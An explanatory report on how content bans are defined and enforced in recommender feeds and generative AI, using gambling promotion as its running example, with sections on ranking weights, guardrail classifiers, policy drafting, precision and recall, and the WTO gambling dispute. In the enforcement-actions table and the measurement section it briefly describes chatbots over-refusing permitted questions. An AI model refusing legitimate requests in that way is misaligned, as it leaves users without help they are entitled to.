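# Defining and enforcing restrictions on harmful content in recommender systems and generative AI

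## What does it take to ban a category of content?

Content restrictions are rules that forbid or limit a whole class of online material, such as gambling promotion or sexual images shared without the subject's consent. Legislators write some of these rules, and online platforms and AI companies write others into their terms of use. People post and request far more than human reviewers could read, so software applies most of the rules. Somebody must first turn a word like "gambling" into instructions that software can follow.

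A recommender system chooses and orders the items each user sees, as in a video feed. A generative system is an AI model that produces text, images, audio or video on request, together with the product built around the model. Either can expose a user to gambling, which is a good test case because it is legal in some places, banned in others and regulated differently almost everywhere, so no single definition of what is prohibited will work.

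### How a recommender system picks items

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, defines a recommender system broadly as any automated system a platform uses to suggest information or set its order or prominence, including in search results. Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3)* reproduces the articles containing this definition.

Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Recommender Systems 101* (2025) divides the usual recommendation process into four stages. First, the platform removes items that break its policies. A fast, shallow search then selects candidates from the remaining items, which sometimes number in the billions. Next, a ranking model scores each candidate for the user. Finally, the system reorders the list, for example to keep a single source from filling the screen.

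X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can quantify these stages. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the "For You" feed starts with about 1,700 candidate posts, drops any older than 48 hours and passes the rest to a model that predicts 15 kinds of engagement, meaning measurable activity such as likes, replies and reposts. Such predictions are based on how similar users reacted to similar posts, an explanation that *Recommended Selves* (2026) takes from the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan.

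The score is a weighted sum, S = Σ wₖpₖ, where pₖ is the predicted probability of one reaction and wₖ is the value the platform places on it. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives X's 2023 weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. In August 2026 X published new weights, which lowered the reply weight to 5.0. If the model predicts that a viewer has a 10% chance of liking a short video of a man praising a casino's sign-up bonus, a 2% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, those reactions add 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.135 = 0.205 to the video's score under the 2023 weights.

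That sum does not depend on whether the video breaks a rule, and borderline content, which stays just inside a policy, can rank higher if it draws quick reactions. A restriction has to be added separately, either as a filter before or after scoring or as a multiplier on the score. X's code already multiplies the score of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by a default of 0.75. A multiplier of 0.5 for gambling promotion would cut the casino video's score to about 0.10 and let other posts overtake it. Viewers also influence scores, because predicted blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, according to the notes to X's code (X, 2026). The same notes describe a last check that drops posts for "spam/violence/gore etc.", and Bekavac and Mayer found optional filters for gore, adult content, spam and violence. Neither list names gambling, though the "etc." could include it.

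### How a generative system produces an answer

A chatbot generates each answer on request instead of ranking finished ones. The underlying model splits the request into tokens (words or pieces of words), computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Two people who ask "which casino pays out fastest?" may get the names of different casinos.

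Restrictions can be applied at several points. The developer can train the model to decline certain requests. Written instructions can accompany each request and set out what the product allows. Guardrail models, which are separate classifiers, can check the request before it reaches the main model and the answer before it reaches the user. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) tested 33 such checking systems and measured delay and cost as well as accuracy. The paper argues that a checker with a 95% detection rate that adds a dollar and three seconds to every call is not interchangeable with one that catches 90% for a tenth of a cent in a tenth of a second.

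For a ban, the most important difference between recommenders and generative systems is whether the item exists before the request. A recommender selects among existing items, so the platform can label a casino video once and reuse the label whenever it considers recommending the video. It also has time for a second opinion or an appeal. X's code, for example, reads stored labels that X's language model, Grok, assigns to posts. A generative system creates the item in response to the request, so the check has to happen then, usually within seconds, and each new answer needs its own check. There are exceptions on both sides, since a livestream is new while people watch it, and a chatbot that searches the web draws on pages that somebody could have labelled beforehand.

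### From a value to a detector

Restricting a category of content involves the same steps in recommender systems and generative AI: identifying a value or law, defining a harm category, writing a policy, labelling examples, building a detector, taking action and measuring the results. A mistake in an early step usually affects every later one.

A gambling rule may be motivated by worry about people losing money they cannot afford, a religious objection, or a government's wish to keep betting with licensed firms. Each motive calls for a different ban. Someone worried about losses may accept small capped bets, while someone who thinks gambling is wrong will not, and a licensing law lets licensed casinos operate. A company that writes one rule to serve all three purposes will fail at least one of them.

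Legislators, platforms, businesses that build on AI models, and users can all restrict content. Legislators decide what is illegal, which in the EU includes what each member state's law prohibits, according to *EU Should Improve Transparency in the Digital Services Act* (2025), a report by the think tank ITIF. Platforms add their own terms. TikTok's *Gambling and Games* limits gambling ads to listed markets where gambling is legal, requires proof of a licence and bars showing the ads to minors. For generative systems, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a chain of command. When instructions from OpenAI, "developers" (here, the businesses that build products on its models) and users conflict, those from the higher authority prevail. If a sports-news company told its chatbot never to name a bookmaker, for example, a reader's request should not override that rule. Users mostly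 restrict content for themselves. Someone who mutes the word "casino" on X will not see posts that contain it.

A harm category is the named class of content that a rule restricts, and companies set its limits differently. Meta's *Online Gambling and Games* requires advertisers to get authorisation before promoting games in which players both stake and can win something of monetary value. It has separate guidelines for casino-style games without such prizes. TikTok's marketplace went further in May 2026 and banned raffles, lucky spins and most "card breaks", in which buyers pay for a share of a pack of trading cards that the seller opens live, according to PPC Land's *TikTok Shop's gambling policy bans raffles and lucky spins* (2026). Rules can also leave gaps. YouTube's tightened gambling rules of March 2025 did not cover online sports betting or in-person gambling, according to Gizmodo's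 *YouTube Bans Creators From Talking About Some Gambling Sites*.

Most definitions of gambling promotion cover the casino video. The chatbot request is harder to classify because a person who wants their winnings quickly is asking for consumer information, but the answer may also work as an advertisement. Off-the-shelf lists of harm categories give little help. None of the 11 categories that Waibl and colleagues used is named gambling, so a guardrail model could do well on all of them without being tested on casino content. Testers have had to put gambling questions to commercial chatbots separately.

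A content policy sets out in writing what falls under each category and what is exempt. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) splits such policies into three parts: definitions of the labels, the reasons behind them, and detailed rules with exceptions. It counts 3,014 words in the policy of Bluesky, a social network, and 26,298 in Meta's.

Whether the casino video can stay on YouTube depends partly on whether the casino is certified, which the video doesn't show. Under its *Illegal or regulated goods or services policies*, YouTube removes videos that help viewers reach online gambling or sports betting sites it has not certified. It also removes videos that promise guaranteed returns from online gambling, even if the site is certified. If the site is certified and the man doesn't promise guaranteed returns, the video stays up for adults only.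 A documentary that shows the same bonus offer may qualify for an exception.

Policies can go wrong by being secret, as well as by being vague or incomplete. Bekavac and Mayer found that X's released code does not define "spam" or "low quality" but acts on verdicts returned by Grok. They add that a label's name is weak evidence of what it covers, citing a "safety blocklist" in Meta's AI agent Muse that includes the websites of the BBC and *The New York Times*.

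People then apply the policy to real items, and their decisions become the labelled examples that train or test a detector. For a study of Bluesky, two members of Majumdar's team independently judged each of 4,000 posts, and a third settled disagreements. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.813, where 1 is perfect. That is high, but they were co-authors on one project, and a large paid workforce may well agree less. Yet of the sampled posts that Bluesky had labelled as violations, the team judged about one in six to be safe. Unrepresentative examples can also cause errors. If every gambling video in the set shows a roulette wheel, the detector may miss a man on a sofa talking about free spins.

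The detector is usually a classifier, a model that assigns content to a category or scores how likely it is to belong there. Human reviewers often share the work. On Bluesky, software from an outside company assigns labels such as nudity and self-harm, while human moderators assign those for rudeness, intolerance and threats. If the model produces scores, someone must also choose the score at which an item counts as a violation. A lower threshold catches more violations but raises more false alarms. Systems can also miss violations that are similar to those they already catch. Majumdar and colleagues took the 1,000 unlabelled posts most similar in meaning to ones Bluesky had acted on, and judged 34.6% of them to be violations. Chatbot requests can be hard to classify because users don't always name the topic, as when "where can I cash out tonight?" is a question about casinos.

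### What can follow a flag

Flagging content has no effect unless an action follows. The longest official list of actions comes from the EU, where platforms must report their moderation decisions to a public database. The European Commission's *API and Schema* lets a platform record that it removed, disabled access to, demoted, age-restricted, limited interaction with or labelled an item, and requires it to name the countries where the restriction applies. Platforms can also stop payments or suspend the account. TikTok's filing with California's attorney general adds blocking or redirecting searches, and its report to Singapore's regulator mentions screens that viewers must click past. For generative systems, OpenAI (2025) allows for refusal or a "safe completion", an answer that helps only as far as the model safely can.

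| Action | In the gambling example | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The platform deletes the casino video | A detector's error deletes lawful videos too |
| Filter | The feed or the answer leaves the casino out | A direct link still works |
| Demote | The video ranks lower and fewer people see it | Its maker may never learn why |
| Age-gate | Only adults can watch | The platform must know the viewer's age |
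| Block by country | Viewers where gambling ads are illegal cannot open it | Software that disguises a user's location defeats the block |
| Refuse | The chatbot declines to compare casinos | It may also turn away permitted questions, known as over-refusal |
| Warn | A notice about gambling risks comes with the video or the answer | People click past it |
| Redirect to help | A search for casinos leads to a gambling helpline | It misses the person who only wants their winnings |

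Companies combine these actions. YouTube removes an offending video and normally gives a first offender a warning. Later violations can bring strikes, and YouTube can terminate a channel that gets three within 90 days. A company can also choose the wrong action after its detector has classified the content correctly. For example, it might delete a licensed casino's video worldwide because one country forbids it, or leave the video up for children because adults may watch it.

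### Counting what the rule caught

Suppose a platform holds 100 posts, 5 of which promote gambling in violation of its policy. The category's prevalence, meaning its share of all content, is 5%. A detector flags 6 posts, 4 of them correctly.

- Precision is the share of flagged posts that truly violate the rule: 4/6, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of violating posts that the detector flags: 4/5, or 0.80.
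- The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × 0.67 × 0.80 / (0.67 + 0.80), or about 0.73.

If 5 of 100 posts violate a policy, a detector that never flags anything is 95% accurate, so accuracy is a misleading measure. Prevalence can also count views instead of posts, which is arguably what matters in a feed. If the 100 posts drew 10,000 views and the 5 violating posts drew 2,000, prevalence is 5% by posts and 20% by views.

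Precision falls as the category gets rarer, even if the detector stays the same. The detector above wrongly flags 2 of 95 non-violating posts. At that rate, in 1,000 posts with only 5 violations, it would make about 21 false flags and 4 correct ones, for a precision of 0.16. Violations are normally rare. In a random sample of 1,000 Bluesky posts, Majumdar and colleagues judged 2.7% to be violations of any kind, and gambling was not among the labels they checked. Measured against their judgments, Bluesky's own system had a precision of 1.00, a recall of 0.12 and an F1 of 0.22. Every flag was correct, but the system missed roughly seven in eight violations, which a platform could hide by publishing only its precision.

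A chatbot has no fixed pool of posts to sample, so its operator has to decide whether to count requests or answers. The operator also has to count refusals of permitted questions, or a system that refuses everything will appear to make no errors.

Official counts also have gaps. None of the 16 categories in the EU's database is gambling, and the July 2025 update dropped a keyword for "regulated goods and services" that might have covered it. A platform that takes down the casino video under its own rules can file the decision under "other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which also covers many other kinds of violation. ITIF found that the database lacked important information about the types of content that platforms had restricted. To find out how much gambling promotion platforms removed in the EU last year, a researcher would have to search the free-text explanations.

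## How is a harm category written as a rule that can be applied?

A working content policy has seven parts, most of which are visible in Bluesky's rules. The label is a short name, such as "threat". The definition states what the label means, which for "threat" is promoting violence or harm towards others. The scope sets which kinds of item the definition covers. Bluesky's "graphic media" label covers images, so a gory written description falls outside it. Exceptions exclude content that the rule would otherwise cover, such as combat sports and clearly fictional violence in Bluesky's guidelines. Reasons explain the rule's purpose, which helps with unforeseen cases. Borderline examples show what falls just inside or outside the rule, and an order of precedence determines which rule to follow when two apply.

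Rule writers can easily forget to say which label takes precedence when a post fits more than one. When Majumdar and colleagues gave two models Bluesky's rules and a crude post about Christ, one model labelled the post intolerant and the other rude. Both labels fit, and a line ranking intolerance above rudeness would have settled which one to use.

Changing one part of a rule can reverse the verdict on an item. Researchers at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company, used such changes to train the guardrail model they describe in *SingGuard* (2026). They edited the rule that applied to an item, then relabeled the item under the new version. Adding an exemption turned some violations into permitted content, and widening the scope did the reverse. They also varied whether the rule required evidence of intent and which rule took priority.

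### What the extra words do

Meta's policy is almost nine times as long as Bluesky's, and most of the difference is detail. The word counts that Majumdar and colleagues made for four platforms give these rounded shares:

| Platform | Total words | Details and exceptions | Reasons | Label definitions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 26,298 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| TikTok | 10,643 | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| X | 9,412 | 67% | 28% | 4% |
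| Bluesky | 3,014 | 40% | 52% | 8% |

Bluesky's row is partly a reconstruction because the platform does not publish the rules its human moderators follow. The missing details come from the documentation of Hive, the company whose software assigns some of the labels. The true total is probably higher.

Adding details to a label definition mostly narrows the rule. With label definitions alone, the models in the study flagged far more of a random sample of posts than the human annotators did. Adding the details roughly halved the share the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. That makes sense, because "gambling" on its own also covers a film scene set in a casino, a statistics lecture about dice and an office sweepstake.

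When two models were asked to cite the rules behind their decisions, about 40% of Bluesky's 177 rules were never cited by either. Many rules had no occasion to apply, because the test posts came from nine label groups, while the guidelines also cover piracy, impersonation and attacks on the site.

Rules for clear-cut content need less detail. In *Aegis2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of a detector and found that describing each category in its instructions was not consistently better than listing only the names. They suspect that the underlying model had already learned what makes a topic like violence hazardous. When Waibl and colleagues added their list of categories to the instructions of four general-purpose models, three scored lower than when asked only to classify the prompt as harmful or not. However, their test set deliberately excludes borderline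 content, where a platform's detailed exceptions should matter most.

### Three lists without gambling

Companies can borrow a taxonomy instead of inventing their own, but no standard one exists. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that every dataset and guard model defines its own labels, which makes the data hard to combine. Their model, from Nvidia, has 24 categories, nearly all taken from *Aegis2.0*. Its default instructions name the categories without defining them.

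Waibl and colleagues built 11 categories for testing because they found existing lists too fine-grained, incomplete or unbalanced. Some lists had several entries for cyberattacks but only one covering assault, drug offences and harassment together. The taxonomy in *SingGuard* has eight top-level dimensions, including one for benign content, divided into more than 80 specific risks.

| | Waibl and colleagues | Singh and colleagues | *SingGuard* |
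|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | Own category | Own category | Under "unethical behavior" |
| Fraud | Under manipulation | Own category, overlapping with "economic harm" | Split between crime and "unethical behavior" |
| Political content | No category | Shares one with misinformation and conspiracy | Own category |
| Animal cruelty | No category | No category | Own category |
| General moral category | None | "Immoral/Unethical" | "Unethical behavior" |
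| Gambling | Only as an unlawful act | Perhaps "illegal activity" or "economic harm" | Only as a crime |

An advert for an unlicensed casino might count as illegal activity under any of the three, but an advert for a lawful casino doesn't clearly fit any of their categories. SingGuard checks content only against the rules in force, so it can label risky content safe if no rule covers the risk.

Merging categories can put content that needs different responses under one label. A platform will probably want to show a helpline to a suicidal user and remove a hateful post, but it can't distinguish the two cases by SingGuard's top-level label alone, because both fall under "unethical behavior". Ghosh and colleagues split sexual content involving minors from other sexual content, and harassment from hate, partly because they expected customers to want to moderate them separately. This suggests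 that two kinds of content need separate categories if the platform would respond to them differently.

Borrowing a list of harm categories also means adopting its makers' priorities. SingGuard's political category includes advocacy of fundamental change to an existing political system, which might cover a peaceful campaign to abolish a monarchy.

### Writing for a machine reader

A policy-conditioned classifier reads the policy afresh each time it judges an item. Unlike a human moderator, it cannot ask a colleague what a rule means, so it has only the text and what it learned in training. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), prepared with ROOST, a group that builds open-source moderation tools, recommends writing the policy in four sections. The first gives instructions on what the model should do and what form its answer should take. The second defines key terms, and the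 third gives criteria for separating violations from permitted content. The fourth contains four to six short examples of borderline cases, including both violations and permitted content.

The guide advises writers to avoid words like "generally" and "usually", which make it unclear when the rule stops applying. Writers should also send ambiguous cases to a human reviewer and state which policy takes precedence when two conflict. They should specify the answer format twice, once near the top and once before the examples. A prompt can contain several policies, but OpenAI found that each added policy slightly reduced accuracy.

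OpenAI's guide recommends policies of about 400 to 600 tokens, or roughly 300 to 450 English words. Bluesky's whole policy is seven to ten times as long, and Meta's is about 60 to 90 times as long. The range is a rule of thumb for one model, since the guide cites early testing without giving figures and also allows policies of around 10,000 tokens. To fit the range, a company with a long policy would have to split it by category and shorten each piece.

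Shortening a rule can also make judgements less accurate. In *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) shortened machine-written rules for adverts, and scores fell in three of four categories when the model judged each advert once. They suspect that the cuts removed rare qualifiers that decide borderline cases. Most of the loss disappeared when they used the majority of ten answers for each advert.

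A sample spam policy in OpenAI's guide gives each item two labels, one for what it contains and one for what the user requests. A user who tells a chatbot to write a sales message with ten links has requested spam but not sent any. The sample also shows how hard it is to keep judgement out of a rule, since its definition of spam includes "low-value promotional content" and the model must determine what counts as low-value.

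### Drafting a gambling policy

Take a video platform in a country that lets licensed firms advertise gambling to adults, and suppose that the platform wants to protect people from losses they cannot afford. A first draft might read:

> Gambling means paying a stake for the chance to win a prize. Remove content that promotes gambling.

Because the draft requires all three elements, it does not count the following activities as gambling. A free prize draw has no stake, a chess tournament leaves almost nothing to chance, and a card game for matchsticks has no prize of real value.

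A rule against content that promotes gambling is hard to apply because "promotes" is vague. A news report on a betting scandal may show odds and a bookmaker's logo, an addiction helpline's video may mention gambling repeatedly, and a poker coach may explain when to fold. None of them asks anyone to bet, though a cautious reviewer might decide that the coach makes poker attractive. A streamer who plays casino games for three hours may never invite viewers to join him, yet still attract them to the casino more effectively than an advert would. The remedy is to define promotion by things a reviewer can see, such as a link, a bonus code, an invitation or a stretch of real-money play.

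The draft rule removes adverts that the country allows, because its definition covers both a licensed bookmaker's advert and a state lottery's. The revision puts both behind the same age gate. Concern about losses people can't afford doesn't justify treating lottery tickets more leniently than a bookmaker's bets, though a government protecting the revenue from its own games would exempt the lottery.

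Defining gambling by "chance" leaves two gaps. Poker players will argue that skill decides the game. Prediction markets sell contracts that pay out if, say, a candidate wins an election, which involves no dice or cards, and the operator may call the market a financial exchange. Replacing "chance" with "uncertainty" would cover both, but it would also cover an angler who pays to enter a fishing contest. A better definition covers payments whose return depends on a random device, such as cards, or on an event in which the payer does not compete. This includes poker and the election contract but not the angler's entry fee. Share purchases and insurance still need an express exclusion.

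A loot box is a paid bundle of random items in a video game. It involves a stake and chance, but whether it involves a prize depends on whether players can sell what they win. If the policy counts anything saleable as a prize, it treats an ordinary trailer for the game as gambling promotion, so the definition needs further revision.

With those changes, and set out in the recommended four-section form, the policy becomes:

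> **Gambling promotion**
>
> *Instructions.* Label the item VIOLATES, ADULTS ONLY, ALLOWED or ESCALATE. Apply the first rule that fits and give its number. This policy exists to protect people from gambling losses they cannot afford.
>
> *Definitions*
> - Gambling: a person pays a stake, chance decides some or all of the result, and the winner gets a prize. Buying shares and taking out insurance are not gambling.
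> - Stake: money, or anything people buy with money.
> - Chance: a random device, such as cards, dice, reels or a number generator, or an event in which the payer does not compete.
> - Prize: money, or anything the winner can sell.
> - Promotion: a link or directions to a gambling service, a sign-up code or bonus, an invitation to gamble, or more than one minute of real-money play. Play shown in news, documentaries or addiction advice does not count.
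> - Licensed: on the platform's list of gambling operators for the viewer's country, which includes state lotteries.
>
> *Criteria*
> 1. ESCALATE promotion if you cannot identify the service, or if it has a financial licence but no gambling licence.
> 2. ADULTS ONLY: opening or selling loot boxes whose contents players can sell. Other promotion of the game is ALLOWED.
> 3. VIOLATES: promotion of an unlicensed service.
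> 4. ADULTS ONLY: promotion of a licensed service.
> 5. ALLOWED: everything else.
>
> *Examples*
> - A match report mentions the odds. ALLOWED, 5
> - The same report ends with an unlicensed bookmaker's sign-up code. VIOLATES, 3
> - A coach explains when to fold a pair of sevens. ALLOWED, 5
> - A chatbot names the licensed casino that pays out fastest. ADULTS ONLY, 4

The text runs to about 300 words, near the bottom of OpenAI's range. The eight test cases now come out as follows.

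| Case | First draft | Revised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed bookmaker's advert | Remove | Adults only |
| News report on betting | Unclear | Allow |
| Addiction helpline | Unclear | Allow |
| Streamer's casino session | Unclear | Remove if the casino is unlicensed, otherwise adults only |
| Paid loot box | Unclear | Adults only if players can sell the contents, otherwise allow |
| State lottery | Remove | Adults only |
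| Prediction market | Unclear | Human review if it has only a financial licence, otherwise as for a casino |
| Poker strategy | Unclear | Allow, unless it includes a link, a code or over a minute of real-money play |

The revision still has weaknesses, but each is specific enough to fix. Streamers can avoid the rule by posting 59-second clips. A streamer could also call a casino session a documentary, a word the policy does not define. The licence list has to be correct for every country. A chatbot would also need a second label for requests, as in OpenAI's spam policy, because this version covers only finished items.

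### When the key word is itself a judgement

The method does not work for a category like "morally harmful behaviour", because its definition gives people no observable facts to check. With "gambling promotion", two people who disagree about whether betting is wrong can still agree that a video shows a stake, a random device and a prize.

Developers of guardrail models have tried to define such a category anyway, but their definitions barely overlap. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) defines "unethical acts" circularly as "any immoral or unethical content or acts", and adds a long list that runs from stereotypes to defamation. In *Granite Guardian* (2024), "unethical behavior" means things like fraud, theft and abuse of power, and excludes explicit bias. A racist joke is therefore unethical under Qwen3Guard's definition but not under Granite Guardian's, which has a separate category for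 bias. In SingGuard's taxonomy, the same heading covers suicide, gore and the spreading of superstition. *Does Unification Come at a Cost?* (2026) presents a safety test for models that handle both text and images. One of its categories covers acts that seriously violate "social morality, public order, or civilized norms", and people would disagree about whether a casino video does so.

The history of Nvidia's "Immoral/Unethical" label suggests that such categories come from content that fits no existing heading. When no heading fitted a text, the 12 annotators who worked for Ghosh and colleagues could choose "Other" and describe the problem in their own words. The team later sorted those descriptions into nine new categories, including "Immoral/Unethical". The instructions also told annotators to consider whether a text made them feel uncomfortable. Discomfort can help an annotator notice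 a problem, but it does not define the problem well.

The usual remedy is to replace the judgement with a list of observable acts. Wu and colleagues reproduce expert-written rules of this kind for "offensive" adverts. Under these rules, an advert must not show a gun pointed at the viewer, a burning flag, the inside of a mouth or a needle in someone's skin, but it may show bandages. A platform that wants to restrict callous content could likewise forbid footage of someone mocking an injured stranger, instead of forbidding "immoral" content.

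Such a list makes reviewers more consistent, because two of them are more likely to agree on whether a gun points at the viewer than on whether an image offends. It also lets an advertiser check the picture before paying for the campaign. Majumdar and colleagues used a similar method to make their labelling consistent. Two of them labelled 100 posts, discussed every disagreement and wrote rules for the difficult cases before they labelled the rest. Most of their remaining disagreements concerned rudeness, intolerance and threats, where the definitions leave the most to judgement.

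A list of banned content misses new cases and context. One written before image generators existed could easily have missed fake nude pictures of classmates, which almost anyone would immediately have called wrong. A ban on showing people mocking the injured might also block a comedian's joke about her own broken leg. The advert experts evidently noticed this problem, because their list also forbids anything "culturally or religiously insensitive", which brings back the need for judgement. The list also bans sensationalised stories about the Amish, which seems to be a response to a particular complaint. Lists tend to grow in this way.

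### Broad standards and narrow rules

Lawyers call the two approaches standards, such as "drive with reasonable care", and rules, such as a speed limit. The case for standards is that nobody can foresee every harm, and people who want to evade a rule will look for gaps in its wording. A standard against "glamorising gambling" would catch the 59-second clip. It also leaves room to consider who is speaking and why, and it is short.

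The main argument for rules is that they are fairer to the people they bind. A user can read a rule in advance and argue on appeal that it does not cover the post. If a reviewer instead judges the post immoral, the user can argue little except that the reviewer has the wrong morals. Rules also limit the discretion of whoever applies them, which is important if the platform's owner or a government wants certain posts removed.

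Automation changes this argument somewhat, because a single model can apply a vague standard to millions of posts in much the same way. The outcome no longer has to depend on which moderator reviews a post, but it may depend on which model the company uses. When Majumdar and colleagues compared two models on the same policy, one often called a post rude when the other called it safe. The first tended to cite the definition of rudeness, and the second its exceptions. Two of the researchers then judged which decision was better in these cases, and they agreed only 40% of the time. If the people who wrote the labelling guidelines cannot agree on which reading is right, users are unlikely to be able to predict which one a model will apply.

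Some developers add a middle label between safe and unsafe. Qwen3Guard uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or divides opinion, and *Aegis2.0* uses "needs caution". The business that deploys the detector must then decide whether to block such content. Ghosh and colleagues expect a gaming chatbot to allow more dark humour than an office assistant. The label makes the disagreement explicit, but users may never learn which setting the business chose.

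For a category like gambling promotion, narrow rules seem clearly better because most of the relevant facts are visible or can be looked up in a register. For moral categories, it is probably better to combine a list of acts with a broad standard that is used only to send items to a human reviewer, never to remove them automatically. If reviewers keep seeing the same new case, they can add it to the list, much as the "Other" box in *Aegis2.0* led to new categories. This takes reviewers' time, and some harmful posts will stay up while awaiting review.

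### Letting a model write the draft

Writing a policy by hand is slow, and Wu and colleagues, from the University of California, Los Angeles, and the advertising company Taboola, tested whether a language model could do it. Their system starts from a one-sentence definition. The model writes web search queries to find what the policy lacks, turns the results into short rules, discards weak ones, merges duplicates and sorts the rest into sections. It repeats this cycle three times. The researchers then gave the policy to another model and measured how well that model classified content.

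On five standard categories, including hate and self-harm, replacing one-sentence definitions with generated policies raised average F1 from 0.75 to 0.79 with one small model and from 0.81 to 0.83 with another. The advertising test was harder because it compared generated rules with expert-written ones. The researchers removed one section of an expert-written policy at a time and either left it out or replaced it. Averaged over four sections, F1 was 0.68 with no replacement, 0.69 with a single sentence, 0.75 with generated rules and 0.85 with the experts' original rules.

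Results varied widely around the average. The generated rules scored 0.91 on exploitative adverts, against the experts' 0.92, but only 0.60 on misleading financial claims, against 0.83. Wu and colleagues attribute that shortfall to company-specific compliance wording and disclaimers, which a web search is unlikely to find.

Reading the rules would not have revealed the problem. Three senior content reviewers rated each generated rule for clarity from 0 to 2, and the financial rules averaged 1.59, the highest of the four advertising categories, although the reviewers agreed with one another on those rules barely more often than chance would predict. A clear rule can still be wrong, so a platform has to test a draft on real items, including some it already knows how to classify.

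Some generated rules are bad. One, derived from a student newspaper's report on sex offenders' messages, treats sparse use of "I" and "me" as a sign of sexual content. Another lists advice on concealing injuries as a sign of self-harm, although its source describes a child hiding a bruise from child protection officers. Many more describe what offending adverts "may" do without stating what is forbidden, hedging of the kind OpenAI's guide warns against.

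A gambling policy would probably resemble the financial case. A search could find the common tricks of casino advertising and the usual exceptions for news and helplines, which would save a human drafter some time. It would be less likely to find the platform's list of approved operators or the exact warnings it requires, and whether a bookmaker's advert is allowed often depends on those.

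## Why do cultures disagree about what is harmful?

The gambling policy drafted above resolves legal disagreements between countries by checking which operators each country licenses. That check cannot resolve other disagreements, which may arise because people hold different moral or religious norms, interpret the same words or images differently, or differ over how serious a harm is.

### Law, norms, readings and severity

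The same business can be legal in one country and a crime in another. In 2000 a US court sentenced Jay Cohen, an American bookmaker, to 21 months in jail for selling bets to Americans from the Caribbean island of Antigua. Cohen had broken the Wire Act, a 1961 US law (Pauwelyn, *WTO Condemnation of U.S. Ban on Internet Gambling*, 2004). At the time, Antigua was licensing online gambling firms. The two countries' laws would have differed even if their officials had agreed on everything Cohen did and on whether gambling is wrong.

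Disputes about norms are harder to settle with facts, because people who know exactly how a seal died can still disagree about whether anyone should sell its skin. The EU banned imports of seal products and defended the ban on moral grounds against a challenge from Canada and Norway. Opinio Juris' *Morality Play at the WTO* (2013) notes that the EU exempted hunts by Inuit communities and hunts that protect fish stocks.

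Sometimes people share a norm, such as politeness, but attach different meanings to the same object. *XL-SafetyBench* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a thank-you bouquet of chrysanthemums, which can upset a French recipient because the flowers signify death in France.

People who agree on what a post means and whether it is legal can still disagree about how serious it is. According to *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), insulting the royal family in Thailand has legal consequences, but criticising it is not illegal. Some people consider such criticism acceptable and others do not. Two Thais might agree that a post is lawful, critical and a little rude, but disagree about whether rudeness towards the king is trivial or serious.

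A viewer who reports the casino video from earlier might mean that the casino has no licence, that betting is a sin, that the bonus looks like free money, or that the platform treats a serious problem as a minor one. If the reporting form offers only a "harmful" button, the platform cannot tell which of these the viewer means. It needs to know because a country block solves a legal problem, clearer wording fixes a misleading bonus offer, and a religious objection may call for a filter that the viewer can switch on.

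### How trade judges handled "public morals"

Cohen's conviction led to a case in which international judges had to decide how far a country may rely on its own morals. Antigua and Barbuda complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in March 2003. The United States had promised, under a treaty on trade in services, to open its market to foreign gambling services, but three federal laws prohibited remote gambling: the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act.

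A panel ruled in November 2004 that the US laws restricted trade, and the Appellate Body agreed in April 2005. The United States therefore had to rely on the treaty's exception for measures "necessary to protect public morals or to maintain public order".

The WTO panel defined public morals as the "standards of right and wrong conduct" that a community or nation upholds, or that others uphold for it. It added that these standards vary between places and over time with prevailing social, cultural, ethical and religious values. It defined public order as the preservation of a society's fundamental interests, and a footnote in the treaty lets countries invoke public order only against genuine and sufficiently serious threats. The Appellate Body upheld the finding that the American concerns fell within public morals and public order.

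Neither set of judges decided whether gambling is immoral. The panel relied on congressional reports and testimony to establish what the United States was protecting. These listed money laundering, organised crime, fraud, underage gambling and gambling addiction. Most of those are practical harms that could also worry someone with no moral objection to betting.

The United States then had to show that its ban was necessary. To decide this, judges weigh the importance of the interest, how much the measure contributes to it and how much it restricts trade. They also compare the measure with any less restrictive alternative the other side proposes. The panel ruled against the United States for refusing to negotiate with Antigua. The Appellate Body reversed that ruling, reasoning that a ban cannot be compared with talks whose outcome is unknown. Antigua had proposed no other workable alternative,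 so the Appellate Body found the ban necessary.

The defence partly failed on the last condition, which forbids applying a measure in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably. The United States argued that it banned all remote gambling, foreign or domestic. However, its Interstate Horseracing Act appeared to let Americans bet on horse races by phone or online across state lines if both states allowed it. The United States could have argued that racing deserved different treatment, but it had based its defence on treating foreign and domestic gambling the same. Antigua also named four American firms that took remote bets and had apparently escaped prosecution. The Appellate Body thought this evidence too weak to prove discrimination, so the defence failed only on the racing law.

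Taipei Times (2005) reported that the United States and Antigua both claimed victory. They soon disagreed about whether the United States had complied, and in December 2007 an arbitrator allowed Antigua to seek retaliation through intellectual property, according to International Law Group's *World Trade Organization*. The US trade office still lists the dispute as pending on its page *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*.

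Later panels have applied the definition of public morals generously. Opinio Juris called the standard "exceedingly easy to satisfy" after the panel's report in the seal case. International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Scope of Public Morals in GATT Article XX(a)* (2017) quotes a panel that accepted that Brazil's wish to bridge the digital divide was a matter of public morals. That panel said a state's discretion has limits, but it deferred to Brazil.

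If nearly any public concern qualifies, the main test is whether a government can show that its measure is necessary and even-handed. A content policy could face the same test, and one that restricted gambling but exempted the state lottery would probably fail.

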